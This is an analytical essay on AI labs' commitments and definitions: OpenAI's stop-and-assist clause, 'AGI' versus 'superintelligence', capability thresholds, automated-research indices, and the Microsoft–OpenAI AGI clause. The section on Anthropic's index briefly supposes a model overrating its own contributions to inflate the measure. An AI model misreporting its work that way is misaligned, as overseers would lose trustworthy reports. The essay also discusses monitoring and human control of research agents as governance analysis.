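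This trigger is a forecast, so the clause is meant to take effect before anyone has built AGI. That makes sense, because helping a finished project would do little for its safety. But the Charter does not name anyone to make the forecast or to judge whether the other project shares the right values, takes safety seriously and is ahead of OpenAI.

These judgments would have been hard to make about Anthropic, for example. In late 2024, Dario Amodei extrapolated from recent progress to powerful AI in 2026 or 2027, which could be taken to mean that a safety-minded project was within two years of success. But he had not put the odds above even, and his "powerful AI" is not the same as the Charter's AGI. Altman would also soon claim that OpenAI itself knew how to build AGI. OpenAI would have had to settle these questions while competing with Anthropic for customers.

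The decision would presumably fall to OpenAI's directors. Since October 2025, OpenAI has consisted of a non-profit foundation and a for-profit company it controls. The company is a public benefit corporation, which must consider interests other than its shareholders'. However, its board decides how to weigh those interests, as a scholar of non-profit accountability explains in Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission*. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a page by critics of the restructuring, nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. One of the other two, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026. The nine would be voting on whether a company they also direct should give up the race its investors are funding.

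OpenAI once presented the clause as a safeguard against this pressure. *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed it among the features of OpenAI's structure that aligned the company's incentives with a good outcome. Another was a cap on shareholders' returns, so that OpenAI would not be tempted to chase unlimited profit and release something catastrophic. Mint reports that investors put in $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that made the money repayable as debt unless OpenAI became a more traditional business without such caps. OpenAI restructured in 2025.

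Suppose a rival with a good safety record shows OpenAI's directors convincing evidence that it has a 60% chance of building AGI within two years. The directors could still refuse to help by saying that the rival's values are wrong, that its odds are really 40%, that OpenAI is further ahead, or that AGI is too vague for anyone to give odds on. Only the last excuse depends on the leaders' complaints about the word, so dropping "AGI" would add one excuse for not keeping the promise to help, when the directors already had several.

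OpenAI could also escape the promise by declaring that it has built AGI, just as it could by calling AGI meaningless. The clause covers a project that comes close to AGI "before we do", and no project can do that once OpenAI has built it. When Astra came out, Axios reported that Greg Brockman personally believed OpenAI had built AGI. If the company adopted his view, the clause would no longer apply.

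The shift to superintelligence matters more to this argument than the complaints that AGI is vague. In 2018 the goal was AGI, so a promise about the last stage before AGI covered the part of the race that OpenAI considered most dangerous. If the race now continues to superintelligence, its most dangerous part probably comes later, and the Charter contains no promise to help a safer project that is about to build superintelligence first.

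### What "Our principles" leaves out

In April 2026 Altman published *Our principles*, which covers many of the same topics as the Charter. The Charter uses "AGI" twelve times and never uses "superintelligence". *Our principles* is more than twice as long, but uses "AGI" only twice and "superintelligence" once. "Commit" and "committed" appear five times in the Charter and once in *Our principles*, in a commitment to "doing our part to make the future better than the past".

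Word counts are weak evidence about promises, since a single sentence can bind a company as firmly as a dozen. It is more useful to check what happened to each promise:

| Promise in the Charter, 2018 | What *Our principles* has instead, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Stop competing with a safety-minded project that is close to AGI, and assist it | An expectation of periods of collaboration with "other AGI efforts" |
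| Count the mission as fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps others to build safe AGI | Nothing |
| Put the duty to humanity first | Nothing in those terms, though Altman hopes for benefits to everyone |
| Minimise conflicts of interest among staff and stakeholders | Nothing |
| Share research on safety, policy and standards | Nothing |
| Avoid uses of AI that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power | Similar promises to minimise harm and to resist the concentration of power |
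| Do the research needed to make AGI safe | A need to "make safe systems" and continue work on technical alignment |

In 2018 OpenAI said it would consider its mission fulfilled even if somebody else built AGI, provided that OpenAI's work had helped (second row). That made it reasonable to promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it. In 2026 Altman's stated aim was to put "truly general AI" in as many hands as possible, and he defended buying huge amounts of computing power as a way to do that. A company with this aim has less reason to think it could succeed by helping someone else.

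The principles also contain things the Charter lacks. Altman wants key decisions about AI to be made through democratic processes, not just by AI labs, and he promises to use the OpenAI Foundation's resources against new risks. Heise noted that the new text deals with problems people already face, whereas the Charter was mostly about the long-term risks of AGI.

Some journalists concluded that OpenAI had abandoned its promise to step aside. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026), published by Euronews, states in a section heading that OpenAI will no longer do so. index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* calls the new text a "180-degree shift" and claims it implies that OpenAI will, if necessary, put being competitive above AI for everyone. This claim goes beyond the text. Altman's only example of a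 trade-off is giving users less freedom in return for more protection from AI's risks, and he doesn't mention competition there. He doesn't mention stepping aside either, so the principles neither repeat the promise nor cancel it.

OpenAI still had the full text of the Charter on its website in mid-August 2026, including the clause and the example of a trigger. After Astra's launch in September, Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* pointed out that the Charter's definition of AGI still stood.

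It is less clear how much the Charter still counts inside the company. OpenAI wrote in 2018 that the Charter would guide it throughout the development of AGI. In its public policy agenda of June 2026, OpenAI wrote that five core principles guide its work, and linked to Altman's text. Altman had promised in that text to be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". But he did not mention the Charter, so readers could not tell from his text whether the promise to stop and assist still held.

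### Whether OpenAI still treats AGI as meaningful

An obvious reply to this charge is that OpenAI never dropped AGI. *Built for broad benefit*, which was on OpenAI's website in June 2026, repeats the mission sentence, including the term AGI, as do the company's principles and policy agenda. Brockman was also still treating AGI as a meaningful idea that spring, when he told Big Technology that text models were going to reach it.

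OpenAI had another reason to keep the word that spring. The Indian Express' *What does AGI mean for OpenAI now* points out that the principles appeared shortly before the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, where the company's vision of AGI was a central issue. That would have been a bad time to remove AGI from the mission. The mission sentence may still be sincere, but the timing makes it weaker evidence of what Altman thought about the term.

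A company can try to make sure that AGI benefits everyone without deciding whether a given system is AGI. To follow the stop-and-assist clause, however, OpenAI has to know when a project is close to AGI. The mission sentence therefore shows that AGI still matters to OpenAI as an ideal, but not that anyone there still watches for its arrival.

Statements by OpenAI's leaders around Astra's launch support the second step of the argument better than anything from 2025. A few days before the launch, Altman told the Sources podcast that AGI was "at best" a very poorly defined term, and that he had been about to call it "an irrelevant marketing term", according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*. At the launch briefing, a reporter asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. He answered that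 the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, since OpenAI had renegotiated its deal with Microsoft that April, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The New Stack reported the exchange, which Siegler (2026) quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

If Brockman meant it when he called AGI a spiritual concept, nothing can trigger the Charter's clause, because nobody can judge whether the chance of building such a thing is better than even. He may not have had the Charter in mind, since he was answering a question about a formal declaration, and he may have chosen his words quickly at a press briefing. Siegler found the remarks flippant and was disappointed that OpenAI had started using AGI as the marketing term it had become.

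OpenAI also made little effort to apply the Charter's test. Its GDPval benchmark covers economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations and comes closer to the Charter's definition than the mathematics and puzzle scores OpenAI published for Astra. Tech Trenches notes that GDPval appeared in neither the launch announcement nor the system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model. The missing score doesn't show whether Astra was AGI, and even a high one would not have proved that it was. But a company that expected to act on the Charter's definition would want to know how close its own and its rivals' models were to meeting it.

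The other main reply is that *Our principles* contains a replacement for the old clause. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to make sure they have solved serious problems "before proceeding further with our work". The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* mentions this and notes that, in another principle, OpenAI explicitly reserves the right to change course.

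In some ways the new passage is more useful than the old one. It doesn't require a rival to be ahead, and it could apply to OpenAI's own models, including ones well beyond AGI. The reason for slowing down would be an unsolved problem in safety or society, which is easier to recognise than AGI. However, Altman wrote only that OpenAI expects to collaborate, which is weaker than a commitment. The Charter also promised to stop competing, whereas two companies can collaborate on safety tests while still competing for customers.

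OpenAI's later conduct suggests that it does not need the word "AGI" to slow down. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 for safety and security work, despite the competitive disadvantage. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said at Astra's launch that OpenAI had to be willing to slow down or stop scaling up if it could not be confident enough of safety, and gave the monitoring of models as an example. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that OpenAI has also called for an international body that could slow AI development. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, of 30 November 2026, argues for limits on superintelligence itself. None of this depends on agreeing what AGI is, but none of it is a promise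 to step aside for somebody else.

### Promises weakened without a change of name

Anthropic's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for what its models could do did not depend on the term "AGI", yet it lasted no better than promises that did. If companies had dropped the term to loosen their promises, one would expect the opposite. The pledge, part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, rested on capability thresholds, which are specific, testable levels of ability, such as how much help a model could give to someone making a biological weapon. Amodei's preference for "powerful AI" therefore made no difference to it.

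In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is nearly the reverse of OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop racing if a safety-minded rival got ahead. Both companies were dealing with the risk that a developer that stops alone may only hand the lead to someone less careful.

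Later that year, Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment, according to Republic World. A company that drops a pledge to pause may therefore still pause, but outsiders have less reason to count on it.

OpenAI also weakened a statement of its own while keeping AGI in it. As a non-profit, it describes its mission in a yearly filing to the US tax authorities. Its 2023 mission statement, quoted by Mint, promised AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, compared the filings and found that the one for 2024 dropped the references to safety and financial return, leaving a single sentence about ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission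 statement 6 times in 9 years*, links the removal of "safely" to OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company. That restructuring is a more likely explanation than any change in what OpenAI's leaders called their goal.

These cases weaken the claim that companies need new words to get out of old promises. But they also show what a vague condition adds. Because Anthropic's pledge was fairly specific, the company had to publish a new policy to get rid of it, and journalists could report what had changed and when. If OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause has lapsed, there is no such date. The clause is still on the website, and a critic who accuses OpenAI of breaking it would first have to show that some other project had come close to AGI, under a definition that OpenAI's leaders no longer find useful. (A specific text does not guarantee attention either. OpenAI made the tax filing public in November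 2025, and the change went largely unnoticed until the following February.)

### What would show intent

OpenAI did make a promise that depends on AGI, so the first step of the argument is documented. The evidence for the second step is mixed. Altman and Brockman have both described AGI as too vague or too lofty to be a definite event, but the company has never adopted that position, and Brockman has also said that AGI is here. The third step is a prediction about what OpenAI would do if a rival met the clause's conditions. Neither Tegmark nor the journalists who compared the two texts cite a case in which OpenAI refused to help such a rival because AGI had no clear meaning.

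Tegmark's charge also requires that Altman called the term useless in order to avoid its consequences. But Altman had been making the same complaint since November 2024, for reasons that many researchers share. He may have believed what he said and still found the result convenient. In a similar case, OpenAI changed its Microsoft contract four months before it welcomed the AGI era, and Tech Trenches calls those dates "a sequence, not a motive".

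Records of internal discussions about how new wording would affect the Charter would be much better evidence of motive than anything Altman has said in interviews. Without them, the fairest test is what OpenAI does with the clause now. It could name the people who would decide whether a rival qualifies, choose a measure of "close", and extend the promise to superintelligence. OpenAI would give up very little by making any of these changes unless it expected to have to keep the promise.

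## Are the new terms better defined than AGI?

A promise about superintelligence would be easier to enforce than one about AGI only if people could recognise superintelligence more easily. Most of the leaders who turned against "AGI" called it vague, but not all of their replacements are clearer. Dario Amodei's "powerful AI" is clearer because it comes with a list of properties that critics can check one at a time. "Personal superintelligence" and "humanist superintelligence" are less clear than AGI as OpenAI's Charter defines it, because they mostly describe whom the technology should serve.

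The developers that kept "AGI" had not defined it precisely either. Fletcher and Vu Khan quote Google DeepMind's 2025 definition, "AI that's at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", and point out that "humans" in such definitions could mean the best person at each task, a person picked at random, or an average of everybody. For example, a program that writes better contracts than a random adult may still write worse ones than any lawyer.

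### Powerful AI and transformative AI

Amodei lists six properties of powerful AI. The first is that the system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. He adds that it could prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch. Theorems make a good test because mathematicians can check the proofs, whereas critics disagree about which novels are good. Amodei also doesn't specify which fields are relevant or how many of them count as "most".

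The system also has every interface available to a person working remotely, including text, audio, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet. It can use them to order materials, direct an experiment or make a video. Anyone with access to a model can check which interfaces it has. But Amodei requires the system to do all these things with a skill "exceeding that of the most capable humans in the world". This is a higher standard than a Nobel Prize winner's, and it covers many activities that have no Nobel Prize.

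Amodei's definition requires the system to autonomously complete tasks that take hours, days or weeks, as a smart employee would, asking for clarification when necessary. An employer could test this with a three-week project, but Amodei does not say how often the system must succeed or how much clarification it may ask for. It is therefore unclear whether a system that needed help every day would qualify.

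Powerful AI does not need a body, though it can control existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. It could repair a sink only if a robot capable of the job already existed. If most economically valuable work were manual and no suitable robots existed, a system could be powerful AI without being AGI under the Charter.

The next property is that the computers used to train the system could run millions of copies of it, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei noted that the AI systems of 2024 already read and wrote about that fast, so the speed requirement excluded very little. Speed matters more for how much work the system could do. A million copies at ten times human speed could do the work of ten million people if nothing else held them up, but Amodei expects that something often would, since cells in an experiment grow at the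 same rate however fast the scientist works. The number of copies depends on the developer's chips as well as on the model, and outsiders often know little about either.

Finally, the copies can work separately on unrelated tasks or cooperate as people do, perhaps with groups of them specialised for particular jobs.

Amodei admits "room for disagreement" about this definition, and several of its terms are vague. But because it lists six properties, a critic can name the one a system lacks, and a developer who claims to have built powerful AI has to claim all six. This makes it a better definition than "generally smarter than humans", OpenAI's other description of AGI. The list does not require a system to keep learning after release, which fits Amodei's view that AI could transform medicine without that ability.

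Ben Mann, who co-founded Anthropic with Amodei, prefers the term "transformative AI" and proposed a different test for it in 2025. As Fletcher and Vu Khan describe it, an AI agent passes Mann's "Economic Turing Test" for a job if it does the work and the employer then hires it without knowing it is AI. Transformative AI arrives when AI can pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by pay. In a firm with one lawyer on $200,000 and four cleaners on $40,000 each, an AI that passed only for the lawyer's job would cover one job in five but 56% of the pay.

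Mann's definition has an exact threshold, and employers rather than AI companies do the judging. But carrying out the test would require deceiving employers in many occupations. Despite the name "transformative AI", the definition also doesn't require society to change, though such change was the point of Holden Karnofsky's original definition.

### Altman's superintelligence

Sam Altman did not define superintelligence when he named it as OpenAI's next aim in January 2025. He suggested a definition that December on the Big Technology Podcast: a system would be superintelligent if it could do a better job than any person, even one helped by AI, as president of the United States, chief executive of a major company or head of a very large scientific laboratory.

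The condition about help makes the definition stricter. Altman drew a comparison with chess. For a period after computers learned to beat the best players, a person and a computer together could still beat a computer alone. Later, the person's advice only made the computer play worse. AI would be superintelligent in Altman's sense only when it reached that later stage in running countries, companies and laboratories.

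These jobs are much harder to score than chess. Nobody can rerun the same four years with a different president, and historians still argue about presidents who left office a century ago. The definition has a high threshold, but people might never agree that a system had crossed it.

### Personal and humanist superintelligence

Mark Zuckerberg's 2025 letter describes personal superintelligence by what it would do for its user. It "helps you achieve your goals", be a better friend and become the person you aspire to be. A supportive relative can help with all of this, so the description doesn't specify how capable the system must be.

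His second letter, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026), is far longer but not much more precise. The closest it comes to a definition is the phrase "superintelligence beyond human capacity". PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, counted 55 uses of "superintelligence" in 6,542 words and found no benchmark or timeline.

Zuckerberg's examples do not settle the meaning of superintelligence either. His own agent plans recipes for him and his daughter to bake at weekends and orders the ingredients, which takes no more than ordinary intelligence. Elsewhere he imagines a "cybersecurity superintelligence" that could break into almost any technical system, and a "superintelligent lawyer" that would give its client an unfair advantage in court. Each would be exceptional in one field, whereas Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers practically every field.

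The word "personal" does come with something like a test. Zuckerberg says that an agent is aligned when it shares its user's goals and values instead of the company's. He argues that people will not adopt agents they distrust, so developers will have solved this kind of alignment once billions of people are using and scrutinising the agents. Users are easy to count, but popularity is weak evidence of shared goals, since more than a billion people use tobacco, which harms them.

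Meta is also giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release meets them. But Zuckerberg doesn't name anyone to judge whether a model is superintelligent.

Mustafa Suleyman first gives a conventional definition, in which AGI can match human performance at all tasks and superintelligence can go "far beyond that performance". But the humanist superintelligence he describes for Microsoft AI would be built around particular problems, tend to specialise in one domain and have limited autonomy. A system confined to medicine cannot go far beyond people at all tasks, so humanist superintelligence need not be superintelligence by his first definition.

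His best example is MAI-DxO, a medical system that Microsoft tested on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Suleyman says it reached 85%, while human doctors reach about 20% at most. He presents this as progress toward "medical superintelligence", but he describes that goal as "expert level performance" at the full range of diagnostics, together with strong planning and prediction in clinics. A system at expert level would match specialists rather than go far beyond them.

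The humanist part of the term concerns control. *MAI's Superintelligence Team is built to pursue a bold new vision* (Suleyman, 2025) describes humanist superintelligence as advanced AI "designed to remain controllable, aligned" and in the service of humanity. Microsoft could show outsiders what it had designed a system to do, but it would be much harder to show that the system would "always" serve people, as Suleyman's longer post requires. In that post, he says nobody he has met can explain how to guarantee that a superintelligence is safe, though he expects specialised systems to be easier to contain.

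The definition still constrains Microsoft. *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that the company will put human control ahead of maximum capability, so critics could fairly say it had changed course if it released a highly autonomous general system. But the definition does not set how capable a system must be to qualify. Suleyman also asks "who gets to judge" whether developers are working for AI or for humanity, but does not answer.

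Descriptions of purpose can cover things the older definitions omit, such as whom the system obeys. A system could meet the Charter's definition of AGI while obeying only its owner, or nobody. A voter may care more about that than about whether AI has reached human level in most occupations. But a description of purpose doesn't specify how capable the system must be, and without that no one can judge whether a company has reached its goal or will reach it within two years.

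| Definition | Is there a threshold? | Could an outsider test it? | Ability or purpose? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI in OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | Yes: better than humans at most economically valuable work | Yes, with a very large study of occupations | Ability | The Charter names nobody |
| Amodei's powerful AI, 2024 | Yes: six properties, some loosely worded | Partly; the number of copies depends on company data | Ability | Nobody named |
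| Mann's transformative AI, 2025 | Yes: half of all jobs, weighted by money | Yes, but only by deceiving employers | Ability | Employers, one job at a time |
| Altman's superintelligence, December 2025 | Yes: better than any person with AI help at three top jobs | Hardly | Ability | Nobody named |
| Meta's personal superintelligence, 2025–2026 | No | No | Mostly purpose | Nobody named |
| Microsoft AI's humanist superintelligence, 2025 | No | Only its specialisation and its limits on autonomy | Mostly purpose | Suleyman asks but does not say |

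### GPT-6 Astra under each definition

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its announcement gave strong scores for mathematics and puzzles but none for the company's own test of economically valuable tasks.

Three days later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described how the company's researchers were using AI agents. People still set the research priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. A person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Those figures run only to July, so they reflect earlier models more than the released version of Astra.

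| Definition | Does Astra qualify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AGI in OpenAI's Charter | No answer | No published test covers most economically valuable work |
| Powerful AI | No | OpenAI is still working toward an automated AI researcher |
| Mann's transformative AI | No answer | There is no known hiring trial |
| Altman's superintelligence | No | People still direct research at OpenAI |
| Personal superintelligence | No answer | There is no level of ability to compare it with |
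| Humanist superintelligence | No, on a strict reading | Astra is a general-purpose system |

Astra can be ruled out as powerful AI without judging its novels, because Amodei's definition has six conditions and one clear failure is enough. The definition calls for more skill than the most capable humans have at anything a person can do remotely, including AI research. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, a target it would hardly need if Astra already outperformed the best researchers.

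The condition about copies would have been harder to apply. Running two million copies of Astra on the 100,000 chips that trained it would require each chip to support twenty copies on average. Whether a chip could do that depends on the size of the model and the efficiency of its software, which only OpenAI knows.

One counterexample cannot settle whether Astra meets the Charter's definition, because the Charter requires a system to outperform humans only at most economically valuable work. Comparing Astra with people in a wide range of occupations would be expensive, but the definition at least indicates what evidence to collect. Zuckerberg has not said how capable a personal superintelligence must be, so no evidence could yet show whether a system qualifies.

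Astra does not qualify as humanist superintelligence, mainly because it is a general system. Making it twice as capable would not change that. A version that could only diagnose illnesses might come closer to qualifying, even though it could do less.

Amodei's and Altman's definitions may also seem clear partly because AI still falls well short of them. In 2018 it was just as easy to see that no existing system met the Charter's definition, which became hard to apply only after models could do a good deal of paid work. People will have similar arguments about Amodei's phrase "most relevant fields" once a model does better than Nobel Prize winners in mathematics and programming but not in biology or writing.

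### Capability thresholds

OpenAI could restrict Astra without settling whether it was AGI, because its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets capability thresholds for particular dangers. In the 2025 version, one way for a model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, without human help.

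The threshold quickly changed how OpenAI used Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that the model might be at that level, and required its researchers to run it in more secure environments. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in the training work that OpenAI analysed. Researchers shifted work to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall, so the total amount of this work hardly changed.

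Amodei wrote in 2026 that powerful AI is the level of AI that raises civilisational concerns for him. But Astra needed special safeguards against cyberattacks even though it fell short of that level. In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues had warned of this kind of uneven progress.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI has also set itself milestones for automating AI research. The Information reported in autumn 2025 that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expected AI systems to do intern-level research by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the first milestone "according to our measurements". It defines an intern as a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days.

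This definition is much narrower than any definition of AGI, and a laboratory can test it on real work. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks its researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long they would probably take a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July in several of these groups.

The definition still does not say how often a system must succeed or how much direction it may need. OpenAI's figure for human interventions covers tasks of four to eight hours, not a few days. The figure also excludes cases in which the classifier could not tell what had happened. Suppose agents clearly succeed at 50 tasks, clearly fail at 20, and have uncertain outcomes on another 30. Excluding the uncertain ones gives a success rate of 71%, but the true rate could be as low as 50%.

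According to OpenAI's post, by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent can run all day and produce nothing useful. OpenAI's researchers were also running more experiments than at any time since it began counting in January 2025, but they had much more computing power by then.

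Descriptions of the 2028 goal also vary. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) describes it as AI that can handle entire research projects autonomously. OpenAI's September 2026 post describes an automated researcher that works "under human supervision". A system that ran whole projects while people watched could fit both descriptions. But if a person had to choose every experiment, OpenAI might say it had met its goal, while readers of Harvey's report would say it had not.

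### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude does. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without people. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains the two levels that matter most at present. At AL3, AI does large chunks of the work under close direction. At AL4, it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic says that AI at this level "leads".

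By August, Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and no area Anthropic measured had reached AL5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic based these ratings on internal work records, including Slack messages.

The share of work that AI does doesn't measure how much it speeds up a project. If Claude did 26% of a 100-day project instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the project would still take 74 days. OpenAI says of its own figures that as agents take over the easier tasks, the tasks that are hardest to automate take up more of its researchers' effort and hold back progress.

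Anthropic admits the method has problems. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* mentions that there is no standard way to measure automation and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-produced work is risky. A model that overrates its own contributions could raise the index without doing any more research.

### Companies that grade themselves

Both companies choose what to measure, collect the evidence and announce the result, and they have a practical reason to do so. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up the development of AI, even when scores rise quickly, because that evidence is inside the companies. It describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and were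 close to the maximum score fifteen months later.

Outsiders can do more when a company lets them examine its reasoning. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. METR questioned the report's use of a staff survey because METR's earlier research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also thought that Anthropic's argument did not account for the chance that AI would greatly accelerate research before automating it completely. A threshold set at full automation could therefore be precisely defined but still be reached too late.

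Most of the conceptual progress since 2024 has come from the narrower measures, but companies did not need to abandon "AGI" to make it. OpenAI published its figures on automated research in a post that begins with its AGI mission. Epoch AI, an outside group, supplied both Anthropic's scale and the categories OpenAI used to sort its agents' work, from deciding what to study to communicating the results. Both developers could report how far AI had automated each category, whatever they called their final goal.

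These measures also cover less than the definitions of AGI do. They show how much AI contributes to research at two companies, but very little about how well it could teach a class or manage a warehouse. Finding out whether AI outperforms people at most economically valuable work still requires the large study that nobody has published.

The narrower claims are much closer to being independently checked. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to its own employees'. The evaluators could rate a sample of the same work without seeing Claude's ratings, then publish how far their figure was from 26%.

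## What AGI triggered in the Microsoft–OpenAI contract, and how it was removed

Until October 2025, OpenAI could have ended Microsoft's rights to its technology by declaring, on its own judgment, that it had achieved AGI. The companies had included this AGI clause in the agreements behind Microsoft's investments, which total more than $13 billion, according to Quartz (2026). They weakened the clause in October 2025 and removed it in April 2026.

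Outsiders can check only part of this history. The 36-page agreement of 2019 became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). Outsiders know the later versions mainly from the companies' summaries and from press reports based on investor documents and unnamed sources.

### The original terms

When OpenAI announced Microsoft's first investment in July 2019, it explained that it needed a lot of money for computing power. It decided to raise this money by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies", mainly through Microsoft, because it thought building a product would distract it from research.

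Microsoft's deal with OpenAI did not cover AGI. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would be void, according to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026). Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI alone could decide when it had achieved AGI.

The 2019 agreement defines AGI in almost exactly the words of OpenAI's Charter. OpenAI wrote those words for a statement of purpose, and they work less well in a contract because they don't specify how to measure "most" work or how much human help a "highly autonomous" system may need. Microsoft stood to lose rights under the agreement once OpenAI reached AGI, and OpenAI alone would decide whether it had.

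The clause made sense for a non-profit that wanted AGI to benefit everyone. Investors would pay for the research and earn a capped return, and OpenAI would keep control of the most powerful technology. Willison quotes a 2023 parable by the finance columnist Matt Levine in which OpenAI builds a benign superintelligence, hands its investors a cheque for their capped return and says "bye". The investors protest, although they had agreed to these terms.

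### The $100 billion test

In December 2024 The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI had added a financial condition for AGI. According to documents OpenAI gave to investors, the company would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum total to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled.

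The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the $100 billion profit test as an addition to the older definition of AGI, which was based on ability, so a system had to pass both. A chatbot that made $100 billion from advertising would not have been AGI if people could still do most jobs better, and neither would a machine that outperformed people at nearly every job but cost as much to run as it earned. Slashdot's *Microsoft-OpenAI Deal Defines AGI as $100 Billion Profit Milestone* and other summaries made it sound as though profit had replaced ability as the definition.

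The profit condition protected Microsoft because OpenAI could not cut it off until OpenAI's technology could earn enough to pay Microsoft everything it had been promised. The Decoder notes that OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

The protection had a gap because the reported wording required only the ability to generate the profits. OpenAI might have used a sales forecast to argue that a new model had this ability years before it earned the money. This gap may be why Microsoft, according to Fortune, still worried in 2025 that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

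A source also told The Information that Microsoft would get access to any technology OpenAI developed by 2030. If that included AGI, the AGI clause was much less of a near-term risk to Microsoft than most accounts suggest. It is impossible to tell how the promise fitted with the clause without the text of the 2023 agreement.

### The October 2025 terms

In 2025, OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* reports that OpenAI stood to lose up to $10 billion if it did not finish converting to a for-profit company by New Year's Eve. This put Microsoft in a strong position to renegotiate the clause.

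OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft (2025) published the new terms in matching posts on 28 October. Microsoft supported the restructuring and held about 27% of the new company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it.

Even a verified declaration would no longer have cut Microsoft off. Its rights to OpenAI's models and products now ran through 2032 and included models built after AGI. It would have lost these things instead:

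- **Exclusivity.** Microsoft had exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property until AGI. Until then, OpenAI also had to offer its API, the service through which other companies build on its models, only on Microsoft's Azure cloud.
- **Research secrets.** Microsoft had rights to the confidential methods OpenAI used to develop its models until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. It would have kept its rights to the models' weights and architecture, so it could have gone on running them without learning how OpenAI made the next ones.
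- **The revenue share.** OpenAI paid Microsoft a percentage of its revenue, and this agreement would have lasted until the panel verified AGI.

The new terms also let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other partners, which the earlier agreement had barred. If it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so, its models would be subject to a limit on computing power until OpenAI declared AGI. The companies gave no figure, but described the limit as significantly larger than the systems then used to train leading models. The ban had already ended when Microsoft announced its superintelligence team nine days later, so the new name was not a way around it, contrary to what M.G. Siegler had suspected.

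With the panel, OpenAI was no longer the only judge of its claim to have reached AGI, but the experts still needed a definition to apply. The companies did not publish that definition, and it is unclear whether it still included the $100 billion condition. They also did not announce who would appoint the experts.

The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* compares the clause with contracts that handle uncertain events better. Investors in a catastrophe bond lose money if a specified disaster happens. Issuers have moved away from triggers such as a government's declaration of an emergency, toward easily observed ones such as the wind speed at a named place. In biotech mergers, a buyer may promise an extra payment if the US Food and Drug Administration approves an experimental drug by a certain date.

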